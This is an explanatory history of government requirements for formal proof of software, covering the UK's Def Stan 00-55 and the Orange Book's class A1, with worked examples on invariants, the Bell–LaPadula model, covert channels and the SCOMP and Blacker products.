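# Government mandates for formal verification: Def Stan 00-55 and class A1 of the Orange Book

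## What it means to require proof of software

Def Stan 00-55 and class A1 of the Orange Book were defence standards, one British and one American, under which governments asked suppliers to support their software with mathematical proof. The Orange Book, formally the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, was first published by the US Department of Defense in 1983 and became a department standard in 1985. It graded computer systems from D, the lowest class, to A1, which required a formally verified design. Few products earned A1. Def Stan 00-55, which the UK Ministry of Defence issued in interim form in 1991, required formal methods for safety-critical software in military equipment. The ministry later softened this requirement, declared the standard obsolete, and then brought it back in another form. Some AI safety researchers now want developers to prove that AI systems are safe,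 and these two standards are probably the closest precedents for such a rule.

Formal methods are mathematically based techniques for specifying software and reasoning about it. They start from a formal specification, which is a statement of what a system must do, written in a language with exact mathematical meaning. "Keep the tank reasonably full" is too ambiguous to be one, because two engineers can interpret it differently. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design or program satisfies its formal specification. As in a geometry proof, a fixed rule justifies each step, so a colleague or a machine can check it.

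### A small proof

NASA's *Formal Methods Specification and Verification Guidebook for Software and Computer Systems* (1995) gives the example of a tank that holds at most 10 units of cooling water. The plant uses 1 unit between consecutive readings of the water level. When a reading shows 1 unit or less, the control system adds 9. The property to prove is that the level always stays between 0 and 10.

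Write L for the level at some reading, always a whole number, and fill(L) for the level once any refilling is over:

- fill(L) = L + 9, if L is 1 or less
- fill(L) = L, otherwise

The guidebook's first formula for the next reading, L + fill(L) − 1, contains an error that most readers would miss. It is meant to take the water already there, add the water that flows in, and subtract the water used. But fill(L) is the new level, not the amount added, so the formula counts the old water twice. When L = 9, it gives 9 + 9 − 1 = 17, in a tank that holds 10. The correct expression is fill(L) − 1.

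The proof now works. If L is 0 or 1, refilling brings the level to 9 or 10, and use then lowers it to 8 or 9. If L is from 2 to 10, the tank is not refilled, and use leaves the level between 1 and 9. So a tank that starts within its limits is still within them at the next reading, and therefore at every later reading. A property that every step preserves is called an invariant.

With only eleven possible levels, an engineer could just as well test them all. If the tank held a billion units and the refill were scaled to match, testing every level would be far more work, but the proof would still have two cases and take a few lines. This is what NASA means when it claims that a finite proof can cover a potentially infinite class of tests.

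The proof assumes that the sensor works and that the plant never uses 2 units where the specification has 1. It also assumes that 0 and 10 are the right limits, so it would still be correct if the plant overheated with less than 3 units in the tank. And it covers a description of the control system, not the program that runs in it. If a programmer types 2 where the specification has 1, the pump will add 9 units to a tank that already holds 2, and the tank will overflow even though the proof is correct.

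### Design proof and code proof

The Orange Book's glossary (Department of Defense, 1985) uses "formal verification" for two kinds of proof. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), a history of computer security in the US military, calls them "design proof" and "code proof". A design proof shows that a system's formal specification is consistent with a formal model of its security policy, but it establishes nothing about the code. A code proof shows that the program is consistent with the specification.

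A proof of source code still depends on the compiler and the hardware. In 1979, G. H. Nibaldi of the MITRE Corporation outlined a series of security levels in which the fourth required proof of the design and the fifth required proof of the source code. The sixth extended the analysis to the machine instructions that the compiler produces. Hardware proof belonged in the scheme too, but Nibaldi expected it to stay out of reach throughout the 1980s.

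Class A1 required proof only of the design. The Department of Defense left proof of source code to some future class, remarking that it had "proven to be a difficult task" for operating systems. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote an estimate from one early project, a program of just over 4,000 lines, that highly trained specialists verified 2 to 6 lines per working day. At that rate, 4,000 lines would take one person between three and eight years, and the security kernels then under consideration were much larger. (A security kernel is a small operating-system core that checks every access and is meant to be simple enough to analyse fully.) The same estimate put the number of such specialists worldwide at probably fewer than 200.

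In 1985 Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had built one of the leading automated theorem provers, called design proof on its own a "travesty of mathematical proof". They argued that a program with a verified design deserved no trust until somebody had shown that the running program implemented the design, especially if unconnected teams wrote the code and the specifications. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI, which did much of the early verification work, disagreed. He argued that code proofs were irrelevant if the specification was wrong, so the quickest benefit came from finding out that the design was flawed. He added that by the time anyone had proved a system from top to bottom, the vendor would be three or four versions further on.

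These positions conflict less than their tone suggests. Boyer and Moore were right about what a certificate entitles a buyer to believe, as the mistyped 2 in the water tank shows. Neumann was discussing where to direct effort first, which the impossible 17 illustrates. A government that requires proof has to care about both questions, but the certificate is what it endorses.

Neither kind of proof shows whether the property was the right one to prove. In 1985 John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary "System Z", which responds to any request by lowering every user and every file to the lowest security level, so that nothing in it stays secret. McLean claimed that the central theorem of the Bell–LaPadula model, the standard mathematical account of military secrecy at the time, still held for this system. Whether System Z refutes the model is disputed, as MacKenzie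 and Pottinger note, but with any specification there is a risk that a system could satisfy it and still not do what was wanted.

### Why defence buyers wanted proof

The American interest began with time-sharing, which in the 1960s let many people use one computer at once from separate terminals. For the armed services this raised the problem of multilevel security, which means holding data of several classifications on one system whose users have different clearances. In October 1972 a panel under the consultant James P. Anderson told the US Air Force that no existing system could do this safely, and that the resulting inefficiency was costing the service $100 million a year. "Tiger teams" that tried to break into existing systems had always succeeded, even after expensive repairs.

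Roger Schell, the Air Force major who had commissioned the study, concluded that testing by attack was the wrong kind of evidence. If a system survives a tiger team's attacks, the team may have missed one that would have worked. With a mathematical model of security, an evaluator would not have to think up every possible attack and could instead check once that the kernel implemented the model. The Department of Defense conceded in the Orange Book that no test procedure for something as complex as a computer system "can be truly exhaustive".

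Testing checks only a sample of a system's behaviour. Where faults occur more or less at random, a large sample of typical use gives a fair idea of how often the system will fail, which is good enough for many purposes. But an attacker looks for the input that nobody tried, and against an attacker a proof covering every case in the model is far more useful than any number of passed tests. The proof covers only the model, which is an important limit, as the tank example shows. Even so, proof understandably appealed to people who had seen tiger teams break into every one of their systems.

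### Security and safety

The Orange Book is about security and Def Stan 00-55 is about safety. Security involves defending against an adversary. Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency told a computer conference in 1967 that users' programs "must be considered to be hostile". The Orange Book was meant mainly to prevent the disclosure of secrets. Safety involves preventing accidents that cause death, injury or wrecked equipment, which can happen without anyone trying to make the software fail. Software can do such harm only through the things it controls, such as a weapon, an engine or a valve.

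The difference between safety and secrecy affects what has to be proved. A computer that stops running leaks nothing, so it is perfectly secure under a narrow definition of secrecy, but flight-control software that stops running may cause an accident. Still, both safety and secrecy often require that some particular thing never happen, which tests are bad at establishing.

In practice the two fields had different sponsors and shared only some of their suppliers, but their problems can overlap. MacKenzie and Pottinger give the example of the Boeing 777. In some versions, the entertainment units in the seats were physically connected to the flight-critical computers, so the developers, whose business was safety, also had to deal with the security problem of making sure that passengers could not interfere with the flight controls.

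### Function and assurance

A requirement for proof is a requirement for assurance, which is the evidence that a system does what its vendor claims. Assurance is distinct from the system's functions, such as passwords, classification labels on files, or a log of who opened what. Two products can have identical functions and very different assurance if one vendor ran some tests and the other wrote a specification and proved things about it.

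The Orange Book treated security functions and the evidence for them as separate ideas but combined them in its grades, so a higher class generally meant both more functions and better evidence. This was deliberate, so that a programme manager could use a B2 rating without knowing what went into it. But the grades had no good place for a device that did one simple thing and came with a rigorous proof of it, which British critics in particular considered a serious flaw. They suspected that proof was so hard partly because the rules applied it to large, complicated systems.

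The Ministry of Defence's interim Def Stan 00-55, *Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment* (1991), covers the development of safety-critical software, whatever that software does. Unlike the Orange Book, it does not set out graded classes of required features. It also covers the tools used to build and test the software if a hazard analysis shows that those tools are safety-critical. It does not cover the safety of the whole weapon or vehicle.

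### Two kinds of mandate

Neither standard was a law, and they were mandates in different senses.

A British defence standard binds a supplier when a contract invokes it, so a supplier who signed a contract containing 00-55 owed the ministry the formal work along with the equipment. The later sister standard on safety management, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, states that it is solely for the ministry and its contractors "in the execution of contracts for the MOD". Until late in the drafting of 00-55, it was undecided how far the standard would require formal methods. On 11 April 1989 an MP asked whether it would make them mandatory, and the minister, Tim Sainsbury, replied that consultation would settle the extent (Hansard, 1989). Later that month Sainsbury gave much the same answer about how far defence contracts would apply the standard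 at all. By the time the interim version was in use, Bradley (1993), in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*, wrote that it "mandates the use of formal methods" in a large and influential British industry.

The Orange Book's foreword also contains the word "mandatory", but the obligation fell on the department's own staff, who had to use the criteria whenever they evaluated a system's security. Manufacturers were free to ignore them. An evaluation, meaning an examination of a product against one Orange Book class, began when a vendor asked for it. The National Computer Security Center (the Center), part of the National Security Agency, carried out the evaluations, and successful products went onto a public list with their ratings. Even after a product was rated, a responsible official had to approve each installation.

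In the United States, any compulsion had to come from buyers. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985) accompanied requirements that identified the minimum class for particular environments. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to the Procurement of Trusted Systems* was meant to help purchasers specify and satisfy such requirements. A buyer could therefore demand A1, and a vendor who wanted the sale would have to produce the design proof.

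A vendor who developed an A1 product for the open market therefore took the commercial risk of paying for the proof before knowing how many buyers wanted the product. A contractor working to 00-55 already had a customer when the proving started.

### Dates

*The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* traces the British standard to work inside the Ministry of Defence in the early 1980s, followed by a controversial draft in 1989. The ministry's *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997) replaced the interim text, and Jolliffe (2014), in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*, gives the date the 1997 version became obsolete.

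| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1972 | The Anderson panel reports to the US Air Force |
| January 1981 | The Department of Defense forms its Computer Security Center, later the National Computer Security Center |
| 15 August 1983 | First edition of the Orange Book |
| 26 December 1985 | The Orange Book becomes a Department of Defense standard |
| May 1989 | Draft of Def Stan 00-55 |
| 5 April 1991 | Interim Def Stan 00-55 |
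| December 1992 | US agencies issue draft Federal Criteria, which loosen the tie between function and assurance |
| 1 August 1997 | Issue 2 of Def Stan 00-55, now for "safety related" software |
| 29 April 2005 | Def Stan 00-55 becomes obsolete |
| 12 December 2014 | The ministry reissues Def Stan 00-55, now for "programmable elements" |
| 29 April 2016 and 28 July 2021 | Further issues of the new version |

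## What class A1 of the Orange Book demanded

### From the Ware report to the Orange Book

Class A1 grew out of more than a decade of studies for the American armed services. Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation led the first, which reported in February 1970. His task force proposed that a computer keep a security flag for every user, terminal and file, and stop users from reading anything above their clearance. It considered operating systems too complex to prove correct or test exhaustively, and settled for detailed descriptions and flowcharts of each module.

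In 1972 the Anderson panel added the idea of a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program. The panel required it to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely. The size requirement made proof conceivable. A whole operating system was too large to prove much about, but the first demonstration kernel, which MITRE built for the Air Force, had only about 1,000 instructions.

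Nibaldi's scheme of 1979 turned these ideas into seven levels, numbered 0 to 6, each of which included everything in the level below. Marvin Schaefer, who became the Center's chief scientist in April 1982 and helped to write the criteria, describes their development in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* MITRE proposed replacing the ordered levels with a set of requirements from which developers would choose those that suited their application. Roger Schell, by then the Center's deputy director, successfully argued for a short, ordered list. He said that procurement officers know how to specify a purchase but not how to compare rival technical ideas. The first draft came out in a powder-blue cover on 24 May 1982, and the comments on it filled file drawers. After August 1983 the Center's managers avoided reopening the wording because they wanted the other services and agencies to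 accept the criteria as a standard.

These are the classes as the Department of Defense defined them:

| Class | Name | What it mainly adds |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | Nothing: the product failed to meet any higher class |
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Users can restrict access to their own files |
| C2 | Controlled access protection | Individual logins and a log of who did what |
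| B1 | Labeled security protection | Classification labels, and access rules that users cannot override |
| B2 | Structured protection | A formal policy model, rules covering every subject and object, and a search for covert channels |
| B3 | Security domains | A trusted computing base that checks every access and is simple enough to analyse |
| A1 | Verified design | No new functions, but a formal specification and proofs about it |

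Class B3 already required a formal model of the security policy, with a proof that the model was consistent with its axioms. But it required only a "convincing argument" that the system's design agreed with the model. A1 required a proof of that agreement, or as much of one as the available tools allowed.

### The Bell–LaPadula model

The Department of Defense did not prescribe a policy model, but its main example was the one David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE developed for the Air Force in the early 1970s. The model describes subjects (users and the programs running on their behalf) and objects, such as files.

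Every subject and object has a level, which consists of a classification and a set of categories. The classifications, from lowest to highest, are Unclassified, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A category marks a special subject area, such as nuclear weapons. Level (c₁, K₁) *dominates* level (c₂, K₂) if c₁ is at least as high as c₂ and K₁ contains every category in K₂. For example, (Top Secret, {nuclear}) dominates (Secret, {nuclear}). Some levels are not comparable. Neither (Top Secret, no categories) nor (Secret, {nuclear}) dominates the other, because the first lacks the nuclear category and the second has a lower classification.

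The model describes a system at any moment by its state. In the notation that UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) uses, a state is v = (b, m, f, h). Here b is the set of accesses now in progress, m is a table of the permissions that users have given one another, f assigns the levels, and h arranges the objects in a hierarchy. A state is secure if it has these properties:

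- **Simple security property ("no read up").** If subject s is reading object o, then f(s) dominates f(o).
- **\*-property, pronounced "star property" ("no write down").** If s is reading o₁ and writing o₂, then f(o₂) dominates f(o₁).
- **Discretionary security property.** The table m permits every access in b.

The \*-property has no close equivalent in a paper office, where the armed services trusted a cleared officer not to copy secrets into an unclassified folder. On a computer, the officer might run a Trojan horse, a program that does a useful job but also covertly copies secret data to a place where an enemy can read it. Checking every program for such behaviour would be hopeless, but the \*-property makes this unnecessary because it blocks the copying whichever program attempts it.

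The A1 text has a slightly stricter rule, which compares each object's level with the subject's. A subject may read an object only if the subject's level dominates the object's, and may write to an object only if the object's level dominates the subject's. The \*-property follows because dominance is transitive. If f(o₂) dominates f(s), and f(s) dominates f(o₁), then f(o₂) dominates f(o₁).

Bell and LaPadula's central result, the Basic Security Theorem, is an induction like the one for the water tank. Under the theorem, every state a system can reach is secure if and only if the initial state is secure and every change of state meets two conditions. Any access the change adds must satisfy the three properties in the new state, and any existing access that would now violate them must end. If the system is secure after n steps, a change that meets these conditions leaves it secure after n +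 1. In an especially easy case from the UC Davis lecture, a subject at a high level asks to write to an object at a low one. The system refuses, so the state stays the same and needs no further check.

With the theorem, an evaluator can check each subroutine separately instead of testing every sequence of calls. For MITRE's demonstration kernel, which had about 20 subroutines, that leaves about 20 checks. There are roughly 10 trillion ways to call 20 subroutines ten times in a row, even ignoring what each call operates on, which is too many to test.

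### Why a printer needs an exception

The rules are too strict for a working computer. MacKenzie and Pottinger give the example of the print spooler, the program that collects users' documents and queues them for the printers. The spooler needs a Top Secret level to read Top Secret files, but it must also put Confidential documents in the queue for a Confidential printer. That queue has a lower level than the spooler, so the rule against writing down forbids this.

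The designers could either build a separate printing path for every level, which is expensive, or exempt the spooler from the \*-property and trust it never to mix documents. Bell and LaPadula called such programs trusted subjects. Backup programs and network interfaces need similar treatment.

Each exemption adds to the work of proof, because someone must show that the exempt program behaves properly, even when a hostile program is trying to exploit it, as well as showing that the kernel enforces the rules. The drafters therefore replaced "security kernel" as the general term with "trusted computing base", which includes the exempt programs. They also changed the Anderson panel's third requirement from "small enough" to analyse to "of sufficiently simple organization and complexity", which is much easier to claim. Schaefer thinks that in practice the term "trusted computing base" led people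 to abandon the requirement of conceptual simplicity.

### The text, item by item

The Department of Defense listed five criteria for A1 design verification. The first required the vendor to provide a formal model of the security policy and prove that the model was consistent with its axioms and "sufficient to support the security policy".

The second was the formal top-level specification, a mathematical description of everything the trusted computing base does that is visible from outside. It had to cover each operation's effects, exceptions and error messages, as well as any externally visible hardware, including the mechanisms that keep programs apart. The vendor also had to provide a separate description of the same interface, usually in ordinary prose.

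A single operation shows what such a specification contains. Suppose that subject s asks to open object o for reading. A much simplified specification might be:

- If f(s) dominates f(o), and every object that s has open for writing has a level that dominates f(o), and m permits the access, then add (s, o, read) to b.
- Otherwise, return an error and leave b as it was.

The third criterion is a demonstration that the specification is consistent with the model. The proof for this operation is short, because the operation can add only an access that it has just checked against all three properties, and it changes nothing else, so a secure state stays secure. If the designer forgot the middle check, a user with a Secret clearance could open an unclassified file for writing, open a Secret file for reading, and copy the Secret data into the unclassified file. Design proof is good at finding this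 kind of mistake, because nobody could complete the proof for the flawed version, and the step where it failed would show the designer what was missing.

For the proof, the Department of Defense asked for formal techniques "where verification tools exist" and accepted informal ones elsewhere. It expected evidence that matched the state of the art for tools the Center had endorsed. The three endorsed tools were Gypsy from the University of Texas, the Hierarchical Development Methodology from SRI, and the Formal Development Methodology from the System Development Corporation. They helped people write specifications and prove things about them, but they were far from automatic and needed highly skilled operators.

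Endorsement had drawbacks for the tools' developers, who had to convert them to run on Multics, the time-sharing system the Center used, just as other people were moving to stand-alone machines. Endorsed tools also came under export controls. Stephen Walker, who had led the Defense Department's computer security work and made verification research its main technical priority, complained to the National Security Agency that its staff were killing the technology they were supposed to promote. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that he compared the tools to oak trees with vines growing up around them.

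The fourth criterion required the vendor to show "informally" that the hardware, firmware and software were consistent with the specification, by matching each element of the specification with the part of the system that implemented it. In most cases, people did this by reading the two side by side. The fifth criterion is the analysis of covert channels, explained below.

Beyond these five, A1 required trusted distribution. The vendor had to protect the master copy from tampering and have procedures to make sure that the software arriving at a customer's site matched it exactly. A proof about the design doesn't help a customer if somebody has replaced the program in transit. A1 also required tight control over changes to the model, the specifications, the source code and the tests throughout the product's life.

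A1 also combined proof with testing. Its guidelines called for a team of at least three, two of them with master's degrees, to devise at least 25 attacks of their own over three to six months, compared with at least 15 over two to four months for the B classes. A product passed only if testing found no design flaws and "no more than a few correctable implementation flaws". So the Department of Defense expected some A1 products to arrive with mistakes in their code.

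### Leaking secrets through a file lock

A covert channel passes information through something that was never meant to carry it. The file lock is the standard example. Suppose a Trojan horse is running at Top Secret, an accomplice program is running with no clearance, and both can open the same unclassified file. The Trojan horse may read the file, but the \*-property prevents it from writing to it. The accomplice may do both. The system, like most shared systems, does not let anyone change a file while someone else is reading it.

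The two programs agree on a schedule for sending a secret document, with one bit per time slot. The Trojan horse opens the file for reading to send a 1 and leaves it alone to send a 0. In each slot, the accomplice tries to write to the file and records a 1 if the system refuses or a 0 if the write succeeds.

Bell–LaPadula permits every access in this example, because it allows reading down and the accomplice writes only at its own level. The secret passes through the lock, which is not an object in the model, so a correct proof that the system satisfies Bell–LaPadula does not rule out the leak. This kind of leak is a storage channel. In a timing channel, the Trojan horse signals by making the accomplice wait, for example by keeping the processor busy until an agreed time.

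Designers could not realistically eliminate every such channel. A 1976 analysis showed that no algorithm can certify the safety of an arbitrary protection system. A more practical obstacle was that the channels come from sharing resources, which is the purpose of a time-sharing computer. Any process that allocates disk space or processor time across levels can carry a signal, and Schaefer points out that this is true even if the process meets its specification exactly. Designers could slow the channels down, but doing so usually slowed everyone else's work too.

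The Department of Defense therefore set rough limits on the speed of covert channels. It regarded more than 100 bits per second as high, because many terminals ran at about that rate, and less than 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. Where possible, systems were also supposed to be able to log the use of channels faster than 1 bit in 10 seconds. A page of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each would leak in 80 seconds at 100 bits per second, in more than two hours at 1 bit per second, and in about 22 hours at 1 bit in 10 seconds. The last rate is slow for leaking a manual but fast enough for leaking a short encryption key.

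B3 already required a thorough search for covert channels, with a measurement or estimate of how fast each could carry data. A1 added that the search must use formal methods, although informal ones were still acceptable for timing channels, and that the vendor must justify every channel left in the system. Unusually for a standard built around proof, this let a vendor earn the top grade with known leaks, provided that they were slow and the vendor had a good reason for leaving them.

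### System Z and the limits of the model

The file lock is outside the model. McLean's System Z raises a problem inside it.

System Z starts in a secure state. When an uncleared user asks for a Top Secret file, the system relabels everything to the lowest level, as it does for any request, and then grants access. All the levels are now equal, and equal levels dominate each other, so nobody is reading up or writing down. The new state and every later state therefore meet the definition of secure, and the conditions of the Basic Security Theorem hold even though the uncleared user can read the file.

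Supporters of Bell–LaPadula had treated the Basic Security Theorem as a reason to prefer the model to others. McLean, in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, replied that the theorem gives no such reason, since one can also prove it for obviously insecure models. In *Reasoning About Security Models*, McLean (1987) went further and argued that no adequate definition of a secure system can rest on secure states alone. System Z makes the reason fairly clear, because each of its states looks secure on its own and the harm is in the step from one to the next.

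A reasonable defence of the model is that nobody who used it meant to let a computer relabel files at will. The Department of Defense wrote that a trusted system must prevent arbitrary changes to labels, and that data may move to a lower classification only with authorisation. If levels stay fixed while the system is running, which is called tranquility, System Z cannot exist and the two access rules work as intended. But tranquility is an assumption that the theorem does not include, and it is stronger than necessary. ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system of the late 1960s, raised the level of a user's new files to match the most sensitive material opened in the session. This annoyed users, who sometimes could not reopen their own files, but it did not leak secrets to lower levels. A theorem about secure states cannot distinguish this harmless relabelling from the kind in System Z.

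McLean was right about the theorem, but this does not show that real systems built on the model were insecure, as long as their designers kept control of the labels. The A1 requirements could also have ruled out a model like System Z, because the vendor had to show that the model was sufficient for the policy as well as consistent. But the policy was a set of government regulations in English, so people, not a theorem prover, had to judge whether the model was sufficient.

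Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer of SRI had already proposed a different kind of definition, called noninterference, in 1982. One group of users does not interfere with a second group if deleting all of the first group's commands from any sequence of commands on the system never changes the results the second group sees. This definition is based on what users can find out rather than on secure states.

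Noninterference rules out both of the problems above. With the file lock, the accomplice sees a refusal if the Trojan horse has opened the file and a success if that command is deleted, so the two runs differ. In System Z, an uncleared user can read text that would not be there if a Top Secret user had not typed it. But noninterference also rules out a great deal of ordinary behaviour. Even from a message that the disk is full, a user can learn something about what others are storing. Critics cited by MacKenzie and Pottinger complained that it worsened the conflict between security and usefulness. Honeywell's LOCK project was the first to apply it to a real system.

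### Why the drafters dropped class A2

The first draft of the criteria had a class above A1, called A2 or "verified implementation". It would have required a machine-checkable demonstration that the actual system conformed to its verified specification. The draft named existing systems as candidates for every class above D except A2, which it described as well beyond the state of the art.

The drafters removed A2 in January 1983. According to Schaefer, they saw no sense in defining a class that nobody could reach and that they would have to redefine if proof of code ever became practical. They replaced it with a page on what might lie beyond A1, including proof down to the source code, attention to the correctness of compilers and hardware, and development by security-cleared staff in a trusted facility. At least one buyer still demanded an A2 product because it wanted something that would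 not become obsolete.

The drafters had good reason to be cautious. In the late 1970s, a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to verify a kernel for running Unix securely but completed only 35 to 40 percent of it. SRI spent seven years on its Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) and produced a 400-page specification, but its final report suggested that the "PS" might better stand for "potentially secure".

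The figures of 2 to 6 verified lines a day and fewer than 200 specialists support the same point, although they date from 1987 and so cannot have influenced the decision. The first product to earn A1 had a kernel of about 10,000 lines and roughly as much trusted code outside it. Proving all 20,000 lines would have taken one specialist 14 to 42 years. Ten specialists could have done it in one and a half to four years, but that single product would have occupied more than a twentieth of the world's qualified people. The estimate is rough, but it would have to be wrong by a large factor to make A2 look practical in 1983.

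With A2 gone, the link between specification and code depended on people comparing the two, which Boyer and Moore objected to. Their worry about separate teams had a basis in experience. Clark Weissman of the System Development Corporation recalled that on early projects the programmers could not understand the formal specifications. The company then brought in mathematicians to write them, but the programmers got ahead of the mathematicians. The code drifted away from the design, and the specification team ended up working backwards from the code. A proof about a specification written this way comes too late to improve the design, which is what Neumann wanted it to do.

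Neumann's case was strongest when the proof came before the code, because a flaw such as the missing check in the file-opening example is much easier to fix in a specification than in a finished kernel. His other point, that products change faster than anyone can prove them, also applies to design proofs, but less strongly, since an interface usually changes more slowly than the code behind it. The A1 text required vendors to keep the specification up to date throughout the product's life. It was harder for a standard to control whether a vendor used the proof to shape the design or produced it afterwards for the evaluators.

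### Who was supposed to need A1

The DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985) specified which class each installation needed, which the criteria themselves had not done. It set a minimum class for each value of a risk index, which measures the gap between the most sensitive data on a system and the clearance of its least-cleared user. There is no gap if every user is cleared for everything on the machine. The gap is large if a machine holds Top Secret data and some of its users have only Confidential clearances, and smaller if those users have Secret clearances. Assurance was supposed to rise with this gap, so A1 was meant for machines that combined very sensitive data with users who had much lower clearances, not for every machine with very sensitive data.

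Many buyers ignored this. Schaefer recalls a large number of contracts that specified A1 for systems in closed environments, where all the users were cleared for almost everything. A B1 product would have been enough, but the customers wanted the best. The Center's staff argued for lower grades, partly because no product above B2 had yet passed an evaluation.

For some of these customers the proof would have made hardly any difference. An A1 system's proofs concerned the flow of information between security levels. If all of a customer's users and files were at one level, the rules against reading up and writing down would never block anything. The system's sound construction would still have made it harder to break into.

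## The products that sought an A1 rating

The first draft of the Orange Book, in May 1982, named four candidates for class A1, which the drafters thought was just within reach of the technology of the time. Schaefer lists them as KVM, KSOS, SACDIN and SCOMP. KVM and KSOS were attempts to add a security kernel to IBM's VM/370 and Unix respectively. SACDIN was an Air Force communications programme. SCOMP, a Honeywell minicomputer, was the only one of the four to earn the rating.

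Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) recounts that the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Defense Department's research agency, had helped pay for KVM, KSOS and SCOMP. Lipner, who managed Digital Equipment Corporation's attempt at A1 in the 1980s, points out that the builders were government contractors, not companies that sold computers to the public. Honeywell did sell computers, but it gave SCOMP to its contracting arm. Researchers had not yet tackled turning such systems into commercial products.

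The Center wanted commercial products. According to Schaefer, the Defense Department had found that its special-purpose systems became fragile once manufacturers dropped the hardware and developers moved on to other projects. The Department hoped that vendors would build trusted systems and maintain them for a wide market. The Center evaluated products for free, and vendors could advertise the result, but they still had to pay for the model, the specification and the proofs that the evaluators examined.

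### SCOMP

SCOMP, short for Secure Communications Processor, was originally meant to handle traffic between a Multics mainframe and its users' terminals. It was part of Project Guardian, which the Air Force began in the mid-1970s to rebuild the Multics time-sharing system around a security kernel. SCOMP was to have a kernel of its own. Some senior Air Force officials believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving, and the project never had full support from headquarters. Its funding collapsed in 1976, when the new Multics was still in early design. ARPA then paid for work on SCOMP to continue, with the new aim of running a multilevel operating system similar to Unix on the same hardware.

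Honeywell asked for an evaluation in the fourth quarter of fiscal year 1982 (July to September 1982), according to *Secure Communications Processor STOP Release 2.1*. The Orange Book was not final until about a year later. The Center applied the August 1983 edition and found that SCOMP met every requirement of class A1, according to *Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP). STOP Release 2.1*. MacKenzie and Pottinger date the rating to 1985, so Honeywell waited between 2 and 3.5 years.

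*Analysis of a Kernel Verification*, a paper written during the evaluation, calls SCOMP the first commercially available operating system to be formally verified. The proof covered only the design, not the roughly 10,000 lines of Pascal in the kernel or the 10,000 lines of C in the trusted software outside it.

Even the design proof was difficult. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote an account of the work in which the tools were often very slow, hard to use and unable to process a complex specification completely, so people had to do "tedious hand analysis" in many places. The Orange Book allowed this, but it lost part of the appeal of a formal proof, which is that a theorem prover stops when a step doesn't follow. A tired reader may miss the error, just as most readers would accept the faulty formula for the water tank.

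Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version, which never broke even. The company then decided to move the system to newer, more sophisticated hardware and had to choose whether to aim for A1 again. The existing rating would not carry over, since it applied only to Release 2.1 of the software. Honeywell's marketing staff estimated that an A1 system would open up at most 5 percent more of the market than a B3 system. The company decided to aim for B3 and do no more formal work.

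That 5 percent is probably the closest thing on record to a market valuation of proof alone. A1 added no security functions to B3, so a customer who paid extra for it was paying mainly for the formal specification, the proofs about it, and tighter controls on changes and delivery. If the new version had sold as well as the old one, 5 percent would have meant one or two extra machines, and Honeywell would have had to recover the whole cost of the formal work from them. The figure is an informal estimate by one company's marketing staff, but it would have to be far too low to change the decision.

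The 5 percent that Honeywell's marketing staff found is harder to reconcile with Schaefer's recollection that many contracts specified A1, often for installations that didn't need it. Buyers probably asked for A1 and then accepted less, so a vendor who counted requests would have expected a much larger market than one who counted orders. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote one person who remembered requests for proposals that implied strong security requirements, which the buyers later waived or weakened.

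Later versions of SCOMP completed several evaluations in the 1990s, and BAE Systems was still selling a descendant, STOP-OS, in 2014. Lipner calls the SCOMP line the only survivor among the high-assurance systems that the Orange Book was supposed to produce in quantity. It survived after Honeywell had given up on A1, so its long life is evidence of some lasting demand for a carefully built kernel, but not of demand for the proof.

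### Blacker

Blacker was a set of devices for securing the Defense Data Network, a US military computer network. The System Development Corporation began developing it in 1984, and the Center rated it A1 in 1991, after five years of detailed evaluation. The evaluation must have begun while the company was still building the system.

The company's earlier projects, such as the military network Autodin II, had suffered from the split between programmers and mathematicians. On Blacker, the company gave the programmers classes in the formal notation and taught the mathematicians the programming tools and methods. It also had the mathematicians check the quality of all the specifications and design documents, and later of the code for individual units. This took many hours of reading but uncovered problems early.

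Joining the teams partly answered Boyer and Moore's objection to unconnected teams. Blacker's code still had no proof, but the people who understood the specification best read the code while there was time to fix it. The evidence that this helped is the developers' own account, and there was no controlled comparison with separate teams. However, the earlier failures happened at the same company on similar work, so they provide a fairly good comparison.

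Writing the specifications remained difficult. On average, the team wrote and proved each one about three times before being satisfied with it. The developers said that balancing the level of detail in a specification, the number of invariants, and the difficulty of the proofs was "still an art".

In the earlier file-opening example, the author could also specify how the kernel stores its list of open files. That would bring the specification closer to the code, but every proof involving the list would get longer. Invariants also add work, because the author must prove that each operation preserves each one. A system with 20 operations and 5 invariants needs 100 small proofs, and changing one operation means redoing up to five of them.

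A network also fits the Bell–LaPadula model less easily than a time-sharing computer. When one computer sends a message to another, the object could be the message or the connection that carries it, and the subject could be a user, a program or the whole computer. The choice changes what the proof means. Blacker's developers met many such unusual cases and had to go back to first principles to settle them.

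A larger gap in the proof was communications security, the field concerned with codes and with protecting messages in transit. Blacker had to provide this as well as computer security, and the team considered a formal policy that covered both. But they had no example of a formal specification for communications security to follow, and Blacker was supposed to be a working product, not a research project. The developers concluded that a combined proof was beyond the state of the art and more than A1 required. They therefore proved the design only against the traditional Bell–LaPadula model and did no such proof for the communications security functions.

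Blacker was built to protect network traffic, but its A1 proof left out the cryptographic functions. The rules allowed this, though it limits what anyone could infer from the rating. A flaw in the design of those functions could have exposed messages without contradicting anything the team had proved. Other specialists may well have examined them closely using the National Security Agency's own methods, but that would have been a different kind of assurance from the A1 proof.

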